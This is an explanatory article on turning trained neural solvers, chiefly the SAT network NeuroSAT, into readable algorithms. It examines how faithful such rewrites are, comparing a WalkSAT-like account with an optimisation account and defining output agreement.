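# Rewriting a trained neural solver as an explicit algorithm, and judging whether the rewrite is faithful

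## What a neural solver is, and what it means to rewrite one

A neural solver is a neural network trained to solve instances of a computational problem, such as finding a short delivery route or deciding whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. Training adjusts a large collection of numbers until the network's answers are good, and whatever procedure the network then follows is implicit in those numbers rather than written down as steps. A rewrite is an explicit algorithm, short enough for a person to read, that is meant to describe what one particular trained network computes.

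In route planning, for example, people build neural solvers because exact methods become too slow as the number of stops grows, and the best hand-built programs need a lot of computing time to find very good routes. Neural solvers come close to the best route much faster, at least on maps that resemble their training data. Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) give this account in *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, and add that the networks' internal mechanisms remain largely black boxes.

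### Satisfiability

The other standard problem is Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. It concerns variables that can each be true or false. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is a group of literals joined by "or", and a formula is a group of clauses joined by "and". An assignment gives every variable a value, and it satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. The task is to find a satisfying assignment or to report that none exists. Here is a formula with three variables and four clauses (∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not"):

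(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃)

Suppose x₁ is true. The clause (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) then forces x₂ to be true, and (¬x₂ ∨ x₃) forces x₃ to be true. But this violates (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃), so x₁ must be false. Setting x₃ to true then satisfies all the remaining clauses, whether x₂ is true or false. Two of the eight possible assignments therefore satisfy the formula. Adding the clause (¬x₃ ∨ x₁) would leave none, because if any variable were true, the other two would have to be true as well. All three would therefore have to be equal, which the two longest clauses rule out.

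Eight assignments are easy to check by hand, but a formula with forty variables has about a trillion. SAT is NP-complete, so any problem whose solutions are quick to check can be restated as a SAT problem. Engineers routinely do this with scheduling and hardware verification problems. The leading practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). They guess a variable's value, follow the forced consequences as above, and turn each contradiction into a new clause that prevents the same mistake. Solvers based on backtracking search already handled practical problems with millions of variables, according to *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018).

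Older texts often add that SAT is believed to need exponential time. OpenAI refuted this belief, the exponential-time hypothesis (ETH), in October 2026 by releasing an algorithm that beats the conjectured limit. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the theorist Lance Fortnow, describes the result. The algorithm has not changed practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in any computer's memory. Fortnow's later post, Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), predicts that no version will ever beat CDCL and notes that the larger question of P versus NP is still open.

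### Weights, internal states and three kinds of network

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. During training, a procedure repeatedly compares the network's answers with the desired ones and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After training, the weights stay fixed. The internal states are the numbers the neurons produce while the network runs, and they differ from one input to the next. The weights correspond roughly to a computer program's code, and the internal states to the contents of its memory.

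A recurrent network keeps a state and updates it repeatedly with the same weights. A very small one has a single number h as its state and reads a list one item at a time, starting with h equal to the first item. For each later item x it applies

h ← h + relu(a·x + b·h)

where a and b are weights. If a is 1 and b is −1, the state rises to x whenever x is larger than h, and otherwise stays put. On the list 3, 8, 5, 6 the successive states are 3, 8, 8, 8. Real recurrent networks hold hundreds of numbers in their state. One plain design, which Shoham, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Learning in the Wild*, tried out for SAT, computes the new state as tanh(A·input + B·old state), where A and B are tables of weights and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. (A popular and more elaborate design, the LSTM, adds weights that control how much of the old state survives each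 update.)

A message-passing network works on a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges. Each node has a state. In each round, the nodes send their neighbours messages computed from those states, and each node adds up the messages it receives and updates its state. Selsam and colleagues turn a formula into a graph with one node for each literal, one for each clause, and an edge wherever a literal occurs in a clause. The four-clause formula above gives six literal nodes, four clause nodes and ten such edges, plus three special links, one joining each variable to its negation. In each round, the clauses update from their literals, and then the literals update from their clauses and their own negations. All literal nodes share one set of weights and all clause nodes share another, so the same trained network can run on three variables or three thousand. NeuroSAT, the SAT solver the next section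 focuses on, is a network of this kind. It is also recurrent, because every round reuses the same weights.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a collection of items using a mechanism called attention. The network computes a score for each pair of items from their states, then updates each item with an average of the other items' information, weighted by those scores. It repeats this through a stack of layers, usually with different learned weights in each. In a routing solver, the items are the stops. The network's encoder computes a state for each stop, and its decoder picks the next stop based on the route so far, repeating until the route is complete.

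### Functions and algorithms

A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a way of getting from one to the other. "The largest number in a list" names a function, and at least two quite different programs compute it. One scans the list:

```
best := first item
for each later item x:
    if x > best then best := x
return best
```

The other runs a knockout tournament:

```
while more than one item remains:
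    pair off neighbouring items
    keep the larger of each pair
    (an item without a partner goes through)
return the item that remains
```

On the input 3, 8, 5, 6, the scan and the tournament both return 8 after three comparisons. But the tournament compares 5 with 6, which the scan never does, and halfway through it holds the list 8, 6, while the scan holds a single number. Someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell which program was running. The small recurrent network with weights 1 and −1 also computes the maximum, and its successive states are the same as the scan's.

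Training usually constrains the function a solver computes but leaves open the algorithm it uses. Askari and colleagues compared three routing solvers trained on the same problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of points. AM and POMO mostly sweep around the starting point in a fixed direction (AM anti-clockwise, POMO clockwise) while moving back and forth between the outer and inner parts of the map. LEHD shows no fixed direction, and its internal states carry information about several of its upcoming stops.

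A separate line of research, neural algorithmic reasoning, also tries to specify the steps a network takes. It treats a run of a classical algorithm as a sequence of states and trains the network to produce a similar sequence, as *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) describes. This requires a known algorithm that can be run to generate the training data. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) points out that, for NP-hard problems, the supervised form of this training is limited to small instances or approximate algorithms because it needs correct worked examples. Most networks that people might want to rewrite were not trained to imitate an algorithm. NeuroSAT's training data, for instance, contained only one yes-or-no label per formula.

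Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no definition of "the same algorithm" suits every purpose, so we cannot simply ask whether a network and a program share one. Their leading example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The usual modern version divides and keeps the remainder. It goes from 48 and 18 to 18 and 12, then to 12 and 6, and stops at 6. Euclid's own version subtracts the smaller number from the larger, so it goes from 48 and 18 to 30 and 18 before eventually reaching the same answer. Most mathematicians would call both the Euclidean algorithm. Someone running them on a slow processor may well care about the difference, while someone using the idea in a proof may not.

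Two of their further points apply to networks. The first is that a low-level description can fit more than one algorithm. A programmer could implement both versions of Euclid's method on a very basic machine that represents numbers as rows of strokes. The natural way to divide on such a machine is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions can end up as the same machine program. A reader who had only that program could defend either version as the algorithm behind it. A table of weights is also a low-level description, so it may fit more than one readable account.

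Small changes can also add up to a different algorithm. The sorting method quicksort begins by choosing one item to split the list around. It might use the middle value of three sampled items, or of five, or of seven, and no single increase seems to make it a new algorithm. Yet when the sample grows to the whole list, choosing that first item is practically as hard as sorting. Simplifying an account of a network through a series of harmless-looking steps carries the same risk.

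### Three things called a rewrite

People use "rewriting a network as an algorithm" for at least three different products. The small recurrent network can illustrate all three. Training rarely produces weights as neat as 1 and −1. If it stopped at a = 0.98 and b = −1.01, the network would return 7.81 on the input 3, 8, 5, 6.

In the loosest sense, a rewrite is any program that solves the same problem. The tournament program meets this definition because it returns the right answer, 8, even though it doesn't reproduce the network's error and is unrelated to how the network works. For SAT, any CDCL solver would also count, so a rewrite in this sense reveals little about a given network.

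A surrogate is a program fitted to the network's inputs and outputs, with no claim about its internal steps. Someone with a few of the network's answers might propose "run the tournament, then multiply by 0.98". That gives 7.84 on the list above, which is close to the network's answer. The fit is worse on the list 8, 3, where the network returns exactly 8 and the surrogate still gives 7.84. More data and a better fit could shrink such gaps, but even a perfect fit would not show how the network gets its answers. With the neat weights 1 and −1, the tournament program agrees with the network on every possible list, even though the network does not run a tournament.

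The most demanding kind of rewrite describes the network's own steps. Here it would be the scan with an altered rule: if 0.98·x is greater than 1.01·best, replace best with 0.98·x − 0.01·best. This reproduces every intermediate state as well as the final answers, including the odd ones. Research that aims for such descriptions is called mechanistic interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand, and uses the common comparison with recovering the source code of a compiled program. For a network with two weights, the translation takes one line of algebra. But NeuroSAT's state has 128 numbers for every literal and another 128 for every clause, so a readable description has to leave out most of that detail.

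### Why people want one

The most common reason is trust. Shoham and colleagues start by observing that people trust a system's decisions more when they can see how it operates. But people can feel more trust without having good grounds for it, and a better argument is that knowing the procedure helps predict where it will fail. For example, Askari and colleagues trace the poor results of the routing solvers AM and POMO on clustered maps to their rigid sweep. The solvers learned this sweep from evenly scattered points, and it forces needless jumps between clusters. Researchers looking only at average route lengths could have seen that something was wrong, but they could not have identified the cause.

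Others want to prove things about the solver. The plain scan can be proved correct in one line, because "best" holds the largest item seen so far after any number of items, and each step keeps that true. We cannot see a comparable argument in a table of weights. The proof applies to the network only if the rewrite matches it, and the plain scan does not match a network with weights of 0.98 and −1.01.

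A rewrite can also help improve hand-written algorithms. Shoham and colleagues used an idea they found in NeuroSAT to change a rule in WalkSAT, a classical SAT search method, and made it faster. A rewrite might even reveal a method that nobody has written down. The survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) compares this to physicists simulating a process and then working backwards to its laws. It suggests that stating a learned algorithm explicitly could deepen understanding of the problem.

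These aims need different kinds of rewrite. An improved WalkSAT is useful even if its inventors misunderstood the network, because anyone can time it against the original. A proof about the network's answers needs a program that gives the same answers, though it can reach them by different steps. Predicting failures from the procedure, as with the clustered maps, needs a program that follows the network's own steps.

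## A worked case: the SAT solver NeuroSAT rewritten as pseudocode

NeuroSAT learned from yes-or-no labels alone, so its training did not prescribe a procedure. In December 2024, Shoham and colleagues tried to write down what it does. They searched the trained network's internal states for quantities a SAT specialist would recognise, found five, and assembled them into a few lines of pseudocode called "Textbook NeuroSAT". The network is old, but researchers still use it for comparison; *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026), for example, retrains it to predict assignments.

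### How NeuroSAT runs

Selsam and colleagues give every literal node the same learned starting state and every clause node another. In each half of a round, a small network converts the senders' states into messages, and an LSTM combines the sum of a node's incoming messages with the node's own memory to produce its new state. With L for the table of literal states and C for the table of clause states, a round is

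C ← LSTM₁(memory of C, Mᵀ · msg₁(L))

L ← LSTM₂(memory of L, flip(L), M · msg₂(C))

where M has a 1 wherever a literal occurs in a clause, and flip swaps each literal's row with the row of its negation. After the last round, a third small network turns each literal's state into a single number, its vote, and the average vote decides the answer. Nothing in this procedure is random, so the same formula always produces the same run.

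Selsam and colleagues generated the training formulas in pairs. They added random clauses until a formula had no solution, then negated one literal in the last clause to make it satisfiable again. The two formulas in a pair differ in only one literal, so crude statistics such as clause counts cannot distinguish them. After training on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, with 26 rounds per formula, the network classified 85% of new 40-variable formulas correctly.

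On a satisfiable formula, nearly all the votes are weakly "unsatisfiable" for several rounds. Then almost all of them switch abruptly to a confident "satisfiable", and the states stop changing. By that point the literal states have separated into two clusters. Selsam and colleagues set the literals in one cluster to true and the rest to false, then tried the reverse, and obtained a satisfying assignment for 70% of the satisfiable test formulas. The network had therefore learned to search for satisfying assignments, although no training example contained one. It also solves more formulas when it runs for longer than the 26 rounds used in training. On satisfiable formulas with 200 variables, it solves under 10% in 26 rounds and 25% in four times as many.

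Shoham and colleagues ran the trained network for 500 rounds on still larger formulas, with 500 to 2,000 variables and exactly three literals in every clause. They grouped the formulas by density, the number of clauses per variable. Large random three-literal formulas almost always have a solution below a density of about 4.26 and almost never above it, and finding one gets harder as the density approaches that threshold. Densities range from 0.5 to 1.6 in the sparse collection, 3.75 to 4.25 in the dense collection, and 4.5 to 15.5 in the planted collection. To build each planted formula, they picked an assignment first and then drew only clauses that it satisfies. They used only satisfiable formulas because they wanted to study how the network finds solutions.

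They also describe NeuroSAT's training data as random formulas with three literals per clause, but the generator in the original paper mixes clause lengths and averages slightly more than four literals per clause. So they observe the network on formulas outside its training range, in both size and mix of clause lengths.

### From 128 numbers to two

In each round, a run on 1,000 variables produces 2,000 literal states of 128 numbers each. To find structure in them, Shoham and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points spread most. They averaged the covariance matrix, a table of how the 128 numbers vary together, over all 500 rounds and all the formulas in a collection. The leading direction accounts for about 90% of the variance and the next one for about 8%. Each literal is then plotted in two dimensions by its position along the leading direction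 (its first score) and along the next (its second score). Clause states are plotted separately.

The combined 98% means that two scores locate a state quite precisely. The network may still use more than those two scores, because its next update takes in all 128 numbers, and a small variation in some other direction could decide which variable changes.

### The concepts

The most basic concept is the **assignment**. A literal and its negation almost always have first scores of opposite sign, so reading the sign as true or false gives every variable a value in every round. When both literals have the same sign, the researchers make the one with the larger score true. These contradictions are more common in sparse formulas because some variables there occur only negated or only unnegated, so one of their two literal nodes receives no messages from clauses.

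The **majority vote** sets a variable to true if it occurs at least as often unnegated as negated. Take the formula from the previous section:

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₂ ∨ x₃)

x₁ occurs once unnegated and twice negated, x₂ twice each way, and x₃ twice unnegated and once negated. The majority vote therefore makes x₁ false and the other two true, which happens to satisfy the formula. NeuroSAT's assignment after one round matches the majority vote in all three collections. This result follows almost entirely from the architecture. All literals start in the same state, so if every clause has three literals, all clauses send the same message in the first round. After that round, two literals can differ only in how many messages they received.

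**Appearance count** is the number of clauses in which a variable occurs, negated or not. It is reflected in the two scores taken together. When the scores are plotted against each other, the dots form an arch, and variables with the same count lie along a shared curve. The researchers fitted a curve for each count and checked how many variables lay closest to the curve for their own count.

The central concept is **support**. A variable supports a clause if its literal is the only true one in that clause, and its support is the number of satisfied clauses that flipping it would make unsatisfied. Under the majority-vote assignment above, ¬x₁ is the only true literal in the second clause and x₃ is the only true literal in the fourth. The other two clauses each contain two true literals, so no variable supports them. Therefore x₁ and x₃ each have a support of 1, while x₂ has a support of 0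 and flipping it leaves the formula satisfied. Near a solution, a variable with high support probably has the right value already.

In the clause states, a positive first score is associated with having a supporter. In the literal states, support tends to increase with the absolute value of the first score. On dense formulas that the network solved, 81% of variables with support 0 have an absolute score of at most 1.5, and 76% of those with support 1 have one between 1.6 and 2.8. The ranges for support 2 (2.4 to 3.0) and support 3 (2.6 to 3.2) overlap with each other and with the range for support 1. A score of 2.7 could therefore mean a support of 1, 2 or 3, so the scores separate low support from high support but don't give the exact count.

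| Measured by Shoham and colleagues | Sparse | Dense | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory literal pairs | 7.3% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Distance from first-round assignment to majority vote | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Supported clauses with a positive first score | 61% | 89% | 97% |
| Variables appearing twice that lie nearest the right curve | 77% | 49% | 86% |
| Variables appearing six or more times that lie nearest the right curve | 85% | 76% | 96% |

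The figure for support is weak in sparse formulas because they contain little support to encode. At density d, a variable occurs in 3d clauses on average, and a random assignment makes its literal the only true one in an eighth of them. Its expected support is therefore 3d/8, which exceeds 1 only when d is above 8/3.

Shoham and colleagues compared successful runs with failed ones to argue that the network needs the concept of support. The share of support-0 variables in their usual range was 81% in successful runs, 60% in runs that ended within about 1% of the variables of a satisfying assignment, and 46% in runs that ended more than 10% away. (The paper's appendix swaps the last two figures.) The shares for support 1, 2 and 3 also fall steadily, and the paper's two sets of figures agree on those. But this is a correlation. A poor encoding of support might cause the failure, or a run that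 is going badly for some other reason might leave all its states in disorder. Deciding between these explanations would require changing the scores during a run and observing what the network does next, as interchange interventions do.

The last concept, the **backbone**, is the set of variables that have the same value in every satisfying assignment. The researchers took planted formulas with 1,000 variables and a density of 15, picked three backbone variables, and added one clause that the fixed values of all three violate. This made each formula unsatisfiable, although only one of its 15,001 clauses was new. On the map, the three variables moved to the region near zero where support-0 variables usually lie. When the three came from outside the backbone, the formula stayed satisfiable and no variables stood out on the map. The researchers checked about a hundred such plots by eye.

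This experiment also shows that the first score is not simply a measure of support. The three variables ended up with scores near zero despite having plenty of support, since a variable in a planted formula of density 15 occurs in about 45 clauses and supports around six of them. The score may be better described as confidence in the current value, which usually comes from support.

A further test used benchmark formulas with 100 variables and known backbones. In every run that found a solution, all backbone variables had scores outside the range from −2 to 2, while in every failed run at least one had a score inside it. The result for successful runs adds little to the finding about support, because any network that encodes support well must produce it. If a backbone variable had support 0 in a satisfying assignment, flipping it would give another satisfying assignment, and the variable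 would not belong to the backbone.

### The pseudocode beside WalkSAT

WalkSAT is a local search method from the 1990s. It starts from some assignment and repairs it one variable at a time. Seitz, Alava and Orponen, in *Focused Local Search for Random 3-Satisfiability*, give its usual form, which amounts to this:

```
WalkSAT
start from a random assignment
until every clause is satisfied or time runs out:
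    pick an unsatisfied clause at random
    if it contains variables with support 0:
        flip one of them
    else with probability p:
        flip any variable in the clause
    else:
        flip the variable in it with the least support
```

Their version speaks of flips that break no satisfied clause, or as few as possible, which is the same thing as support. Shoham and colleagues print only a skeleton of the method, which picks a random variable from a random unsatisfied clause, and mention least-support flips as a variant. Their own algorithm, in the same notation, reads:

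```
Textbook NeuroSAT
start from the majority vote                  (round 1)
compute the support of every variable         (rounds 1 to 30)
for each round from 31 to 500:
    draw a variable x from the measured flip distribution
    flip x
return the assignment
```

The opening line replaces WalkSAT's random start with the majority vote, and the measurements support this well. The second line is based on the finding that all the concepts are visible in the states by round 30. The loop is based on how the network behaves from round 30 on, when it changes fewer than two variables per round on average, and only literals with a first score between −2 and 2. The flip distribution gives the probability that a variable with support 0, 1 or 2 changes in a given round, which is higher when support is lower. On this basis, the authors call the loop a variant of WalkSAT.

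### What the pseudocode leaves open

Shoham and colleagues warn that their pseudocode is not "an exact mirror" of the network's execution and is meant to capture its guiding principles. They also make no claim about what guides the first 30 rounds. This is a large omission because the network does more than compute support in those rounds. It also changes tens of variables per round and moves closer to a satisfying assignment, and the pseudocode has no line for these changes.

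During training, NeuroSAT ran for only 26 rounds on each formula, and 26 rounds were enough to solve 70% of the satisfiable 40-variable test formulas. So on the kind of problem the network was built for, the whole run can end before the pseudocode's loop begins. Small formulas may settle sooner than the large ones in the study, but nobody has measured when they do.

The flip probabilities are a different kind of gap. The researchers obtained them by counting how often NeuroSAT flipped variables in 100 runs on formulas with 1,500 variables and a density of 4.1, and they report the same pattern at the other dense settings. The central step of the loop therefore flips variables about as often as NeuroSAT does, and a programmer could not have written it without first running the network. The step is a useful summary of the network's behaviour, but it does not explain why the network flips one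 variable rather than another with the same support.

If run as written, the loop would also behave differently from both NeuroSAT and WalkSAT. WalkSAT flips only variables in unsatisfied clauses and stops once there are none. The pseudocode has neither restriction, so it would keep flipping variables after finding a solution, and any flip of a variable with support 1 or 2 would break the solution again. NeuroSAT's states, by contrast, settle once it has found a solution. The loop also picks variables at random, whereas NeuroSAT is deterministic for a given formula. Finally, the support values go out of date after every flip, but no line recomputes them. A programmer could fix most of these problems, but would have to make decisions that the pseudocode leaves open.

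The paper doesn't report running Textbook NeuroSAT on any formula. It therefore doesn't show how often Textbook NeuroSAT and NeuroSAT return the same answer (output agreement), whether their successive assignments match, or whether they respond alike to a changed state. The evidence covers only the separate concepts, so it is unknown whether the algorithm assembled from them solves the same formulas as NeuroSAT and fails on the same ones.

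### SupportSAT-01

Shoham and colleagues ran an algorithm related to the pseudocode, SupportSAT-01, which changes WalkSAT's flip rule. With probability 2/3 it flips a random variable that has support 0 and occurs in some unsatisfied clause, and with probability 1/3 it flips a variable with support 1. They compared it with two other methods on 40 formulas with 1,500 variables and a density of 4.1, starting every method from the majority vote. One was WalkSAT with a 10% chance of a random move, the best setting in a search in steps of 10 percentage points. The other, WalkSAT++, always flips a support-0 variable when it can and otherwise makes a WalkSAT move.

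SupportSAT-01 converged faster than both, and about 1.5 times as fast as WalkSAT. Its advantage over good local search is less certain. WalkSAT++ is close to what Seitz and colleagues present as ordinary WalkSAT, so the standard method already preferred support-0 variables. SupportSAT-01 adds a fixed share of moves that flip a support-1 variable even when a support-0 variable is available. Seitz and colleagues also found that, on formulas with 100,000 variables near the threshold, a random-move probability of about 0.57 works best. That is far from 0.1, although the two studies used different formula sizes and may not have tuned the same variant.

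NeuroSAT converged faster than all three other methods. Part of its lead may come from changing many variables in one round, while the others flip one at a time. Even so, the result is consistent with the gap in the pseudocode, which does not explain the early rounds, when the network makes most of its changes. A support-based flip rule with the same starting assignment does not reproduce the network's progress.

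### The simplified networks

The study also tests the concepts by building simpler networks that share them. One replaces NeuroSAT's LSTMs with a plain recurrent update and learns from the same yes-or-no labels. The other, DetangledNeuroSAT, goes further. Its clauses keep no memory between rounds, and each literal's update uses the difference between its own state and its negation's:

C ← tanh(A · (sum of literal states in the clause))

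L ← tanh(B · (sum of clause states around the literal) + D · (L − flip(L)))

A, B and D are learned tables of weights (constant terms omitted). This network has 91% fewer weights than NeuroSAT. Shoham and colleagues could not train it on yes-or-no labels, so they trained it to imitate NeuroSAT's states over 50 rounds. Before this training, they compressed the states of both networks from 128 numbers to 64.

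The text of the paper says that both simplified networks have "identical" accuracy to the original. The appendix gives different numbers for the share of random formulas solved:

| Density | NeuroSAT | Plain recurrent version | DetangledNeuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| 4.0 | 67% | 70% | 45% |
| 4.1 | 48% | 32% | 32% |
| 4.2 | 58% | 63% | 23% |
| 4.25 | 43% | 26% | 16% |

At a density of 4.2, DetangledNeuroSAT solves 23% of the formulas, while the original solves 58%. The dense collection holds about 400 formulas per density, so chance cannot explain the difference. The claim holds on planted formulas, where all three networks solve 96% or more, but almost any competent method would perform about the same on those. The plain recurrent version comes closer to the original, solving more formulas at two densities and fewer at the other three.

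DetangledNeuroSAT was trained to match a compressed copy of NeuroSAT's states, which need not be the same as concepts such as support and majority vote. The experiment therefore does not establish that the concepts can be taught, which was its purpose. It does show that a much simpler update rule can carry similar information and still solve some hard formulas. In dense formulas, 89% of supported clauses have a positive first score in DetangledNeuroSAT, the same share as in NeuroSAT. A network can therefore represent most of the concepts and still be much worse at solving.

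### The rival account: continuous optimisation

Other researchers looked at networks of this family and saw a different algorithm. Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota (2024), in *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms*, compare message passing to semidefinite programming (SDP), a technique for problems such as MaxSAT, the task of satisfying as many clauses as possible. SDP replaces each true-or-false variable with an arrow of length 1 in a space of many dimensions. An extra arrow y₀ stands for "true". An arrow that points the same way as y₀ means true, and one that points the opposite way means false. The clause (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) then has the value

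¼ · (3 − y₀·y₁ + y₀·y₂ + y₁·y₂)

where the dot product of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. If x₁ is true and x₂ false, the value is 0, and in the other three cases it is 1. Because the arrows can also point in directions between these extremes, a solver can turn them gradually to raise the total over all clauses. At the end it rounds each arrow to true or false. For clauses with two literals, rounding with a random dividing plane satisfies on average at least about 87.8% of the largest possible number of clauses.

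Hůla and colleagues trained a smaller NeuroSAT with 16 numbers per state instead of 128 and no separate networks for computing messages. It matched the original's 85% accuracy. They then ran it on several hundred random formulas with two-literal clauses, treated the literal states after each round as arrows, and calculated the SDP total. The total rose over the rounds but ended below the value a real SDP solver reached. Letting a solver adjust the final arrows further closed most of this gap. The largest adjustments involved y₀, which the network does not represent, so they had estimated it by averaging the states of true literals.

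A rising total is weak evidence for SDP in particular. When every arrow points along y₀ or against it, the total is the number of satisfied clauses, so any method that gradually improves an assignment, including WalkSAT, will tend to raise it. The test formulas also had only two literals per clause, because the SDP objective is simple to state for those, whereas the network had trained mostly on longer clauses. When the researchers trained the network directly on an SDP-like objective for clauses of any length, its accuracy was about 73%, and optimising the arrows on that objective without a network gave about 65%. The network trained on yes-or-no answers did better than both.

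Hůla and colleagues also compare their network with belief propagation, a hand-written message-passing method that estimates, for each variable, the share of satisfying assignments in which that variable is true. The estimate is exact if the formula's graph has no loops and approximate otherwise. To turn these estimates into a single assignment, programmers use decimation: they fix the variables whose estimates are closest to 0 or 1, simplify the formula and run the method again. Hůla and colleagues applied decimation to their network by treating a literal's distances from the average "true" state and the average "false" state as such an estimate. With 16 random starting states and one decimation pass, the network solved 94% of satisfiable 40-variable formulas, compared with 89.1% for 32 starts without decimation and 80% for a single start.

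So the distances carry useful information about which variables are safe to fix. They are not necessarily the probabilities that belief propagation computes, and the network and belief propagation perform very differently. A single run of belief propagation solved 42% of the same formulas. On a set derived from logical circuits, it solved 0.5% and the network solved 85%. Selsam and colleagues had found a similar contrast with survey propagation, a stronger relative of belief propagation. NeuroSAT solved 85% of 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encode graph problems, while survey propagation did not converge to a solution on any of them. Selsam and colleagues concluded that the network had learned a "qualitatively different algorithm".

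Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving*, extended the optimisation account to other recurrent networks. Their main design has one node per variable instead of one per literal, 64 numbers per state and a plain recurrent update. It learns from satisfying assignments rather than yes-or-no labels. On 40-variable formulas, a random assignment leaves about 21 clauses unsatisfied, while the best-trained version of the network ends with about one on average, counting unsatisfiable formulas too. The number falls steeply in the early rounds and then slowly, as in many optimisation methods. But the network can get stuck, and different random starts lead to different solutions. An SDP objective has no points where optimisation can get stuck in this way, so Mojžíšek and colleagues conclude that the network's implicit objective must have a different shape. They propose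 deriving the network's update equations from an explicit objective in future work.

*Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?* (2023) proves that a suitable message-passing algorithm can approximately solve a powerful semidefinite program (SDP) for constraint problems in a reasonable number of steps. A message-passing network could therefore carry out SDP, but the proof does not establish which algorithm a network learns in training.

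### Whether both accounts can be true

The WalkSAT reading describes an assignment that changes one or two variables at a time, while the optimisation reading describes states that all move a little in every round. These are compatible if the assignment is a rounded view of the moving states. The objective that Hůla and colleagues used for longer clauses even suggests why support would appear in such a process. In its simplest form, each variable x has a score z between −1 (false) and 1 (true), and each clause has a penalty

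penalty = product over the literals in the clause of (1 − s·z)/2

where s is 1 for an unnegated variable and −1 for a negated one. A true literal contributes a factor of 0 and a false one a factor of 1, so the penalty is 1 for an unsatisfied clause and 0 for a satisfied one.

Reducing the total penalty by small steps pushes z in a direction that depends on the derivative, which for one clause is −s/2 times the factors of the *other* literals. If any other literal is true, this is zero and the clause exerts no push. If all the others are false, there are two cases. Either x supports the clause, and the push holds z at its current value, or the clause is unsatisfied, and the push is towards the opposite value. Adding up the clauses gives

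push towards the current value = ½ · (support of x − number of unsatisfied clauses containing x)

A variable with support 0 in an unsatisfied clause is therefore pushed to flip, which is also WalkSAT's preferred move, while a variable with high support keeps its value. An optimiser of this kind would change low-support variables first without an explicit rule to do so, and it could change many at once in the early rounds, when many clauses are unsatisfied. Shoham and colleagues observed both behaviours in NeuroSAT. This makes a combined account plausible, but it does not establish that NeuroSAT's weights implement this push or anything close to it.

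The pseudocode and the optimiser account still make different predictions if each is treated as a complete description. When two variables have equal support, the pseudocode would choose between them at random, while an optimiser would choose by their exact scores. A researcher could test which account better predicts the next flip, but no one has published that comparison.

It would also have to use a single network. Shoham and colleagues studied the 128-number original, Hůla and colleagues the 16-number simplification, and Mojžíšek and colleagues mainly a design with a different graph and different training. Findings about one network may not hold for another. For example, Selsam and colleagues trained the unchanged NeuroSAT architecture on a dataset in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of a few small contradictions, and the network learned to recognise those contradictions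 instead of searching for assignments.

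## Stating what the rewrite must preserve

The claim that NeuroSAT runs a variant of WalkSAT is hard to refute because it doesn't specify which variant, on which formulas, or how close the match must be. A testable claim specifies a runnable program, a set of inputs, the aspect of the network's behaviour that the program should preserve, and a tolerance. For example, one could claim that on at least 95% of random satisfiable formulas with 1,500 variables and a density of 4.1, program R returns the same assignment as NeuroSAT does after 500 rounds. Testing a large enough batch of formulas could show this to be false.

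A rewrite that meets such a claim is faithful in that respect. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. A text generator trained on human-written explanations can produce convincing reasons unrelated to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of the explanation. Textbook NeuroSAT is plausible to a SAT specialist because it looks like a familiar search method, but this resemblance is not evidence that it is faithful.

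### Output agreement

Write N(x) for the network's answer on input x and R(x) for the rewrite's answer. If the distribution D describes how often each input comes up, output agreement is

agreement(D) = probability that N(x) = R(x) when x comes from D

Researchers estimate how often the rewrite agrees with the trained solver by running both on a sample of inputs and counting the matches. In the 1990s, people who extracted if-then rules and decision trees from networks called this agreement fidelity. *Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) describes the framework that became standard in that field, which judged extracted rules by their fidelity, accuracy, consistency across training runs and comprehensibility.

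The result depends heavily on D. For example, NeuroSAT and its two simplified versions each solve at least 96% of planted formulas. Any two solvers with that success rate must have the same outcome, solved or unsolved, on at least 92% of the formulas, even if they work very differently.

A stronger claim is that N(x) = R(x) for every x in a stated domain, such as all formulas with up to 40 variables. A single mismatch refutes this claim, but a sample can establish it only if it covers the whole domain. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) proposes an intermediate standard for surrogates. The surrogate must match the network on every observation recorded so far, and the people maintaining it must amend it when a new observation conflicts with it. A surrogate that meets this standard may still differ from the network on untried inputs.

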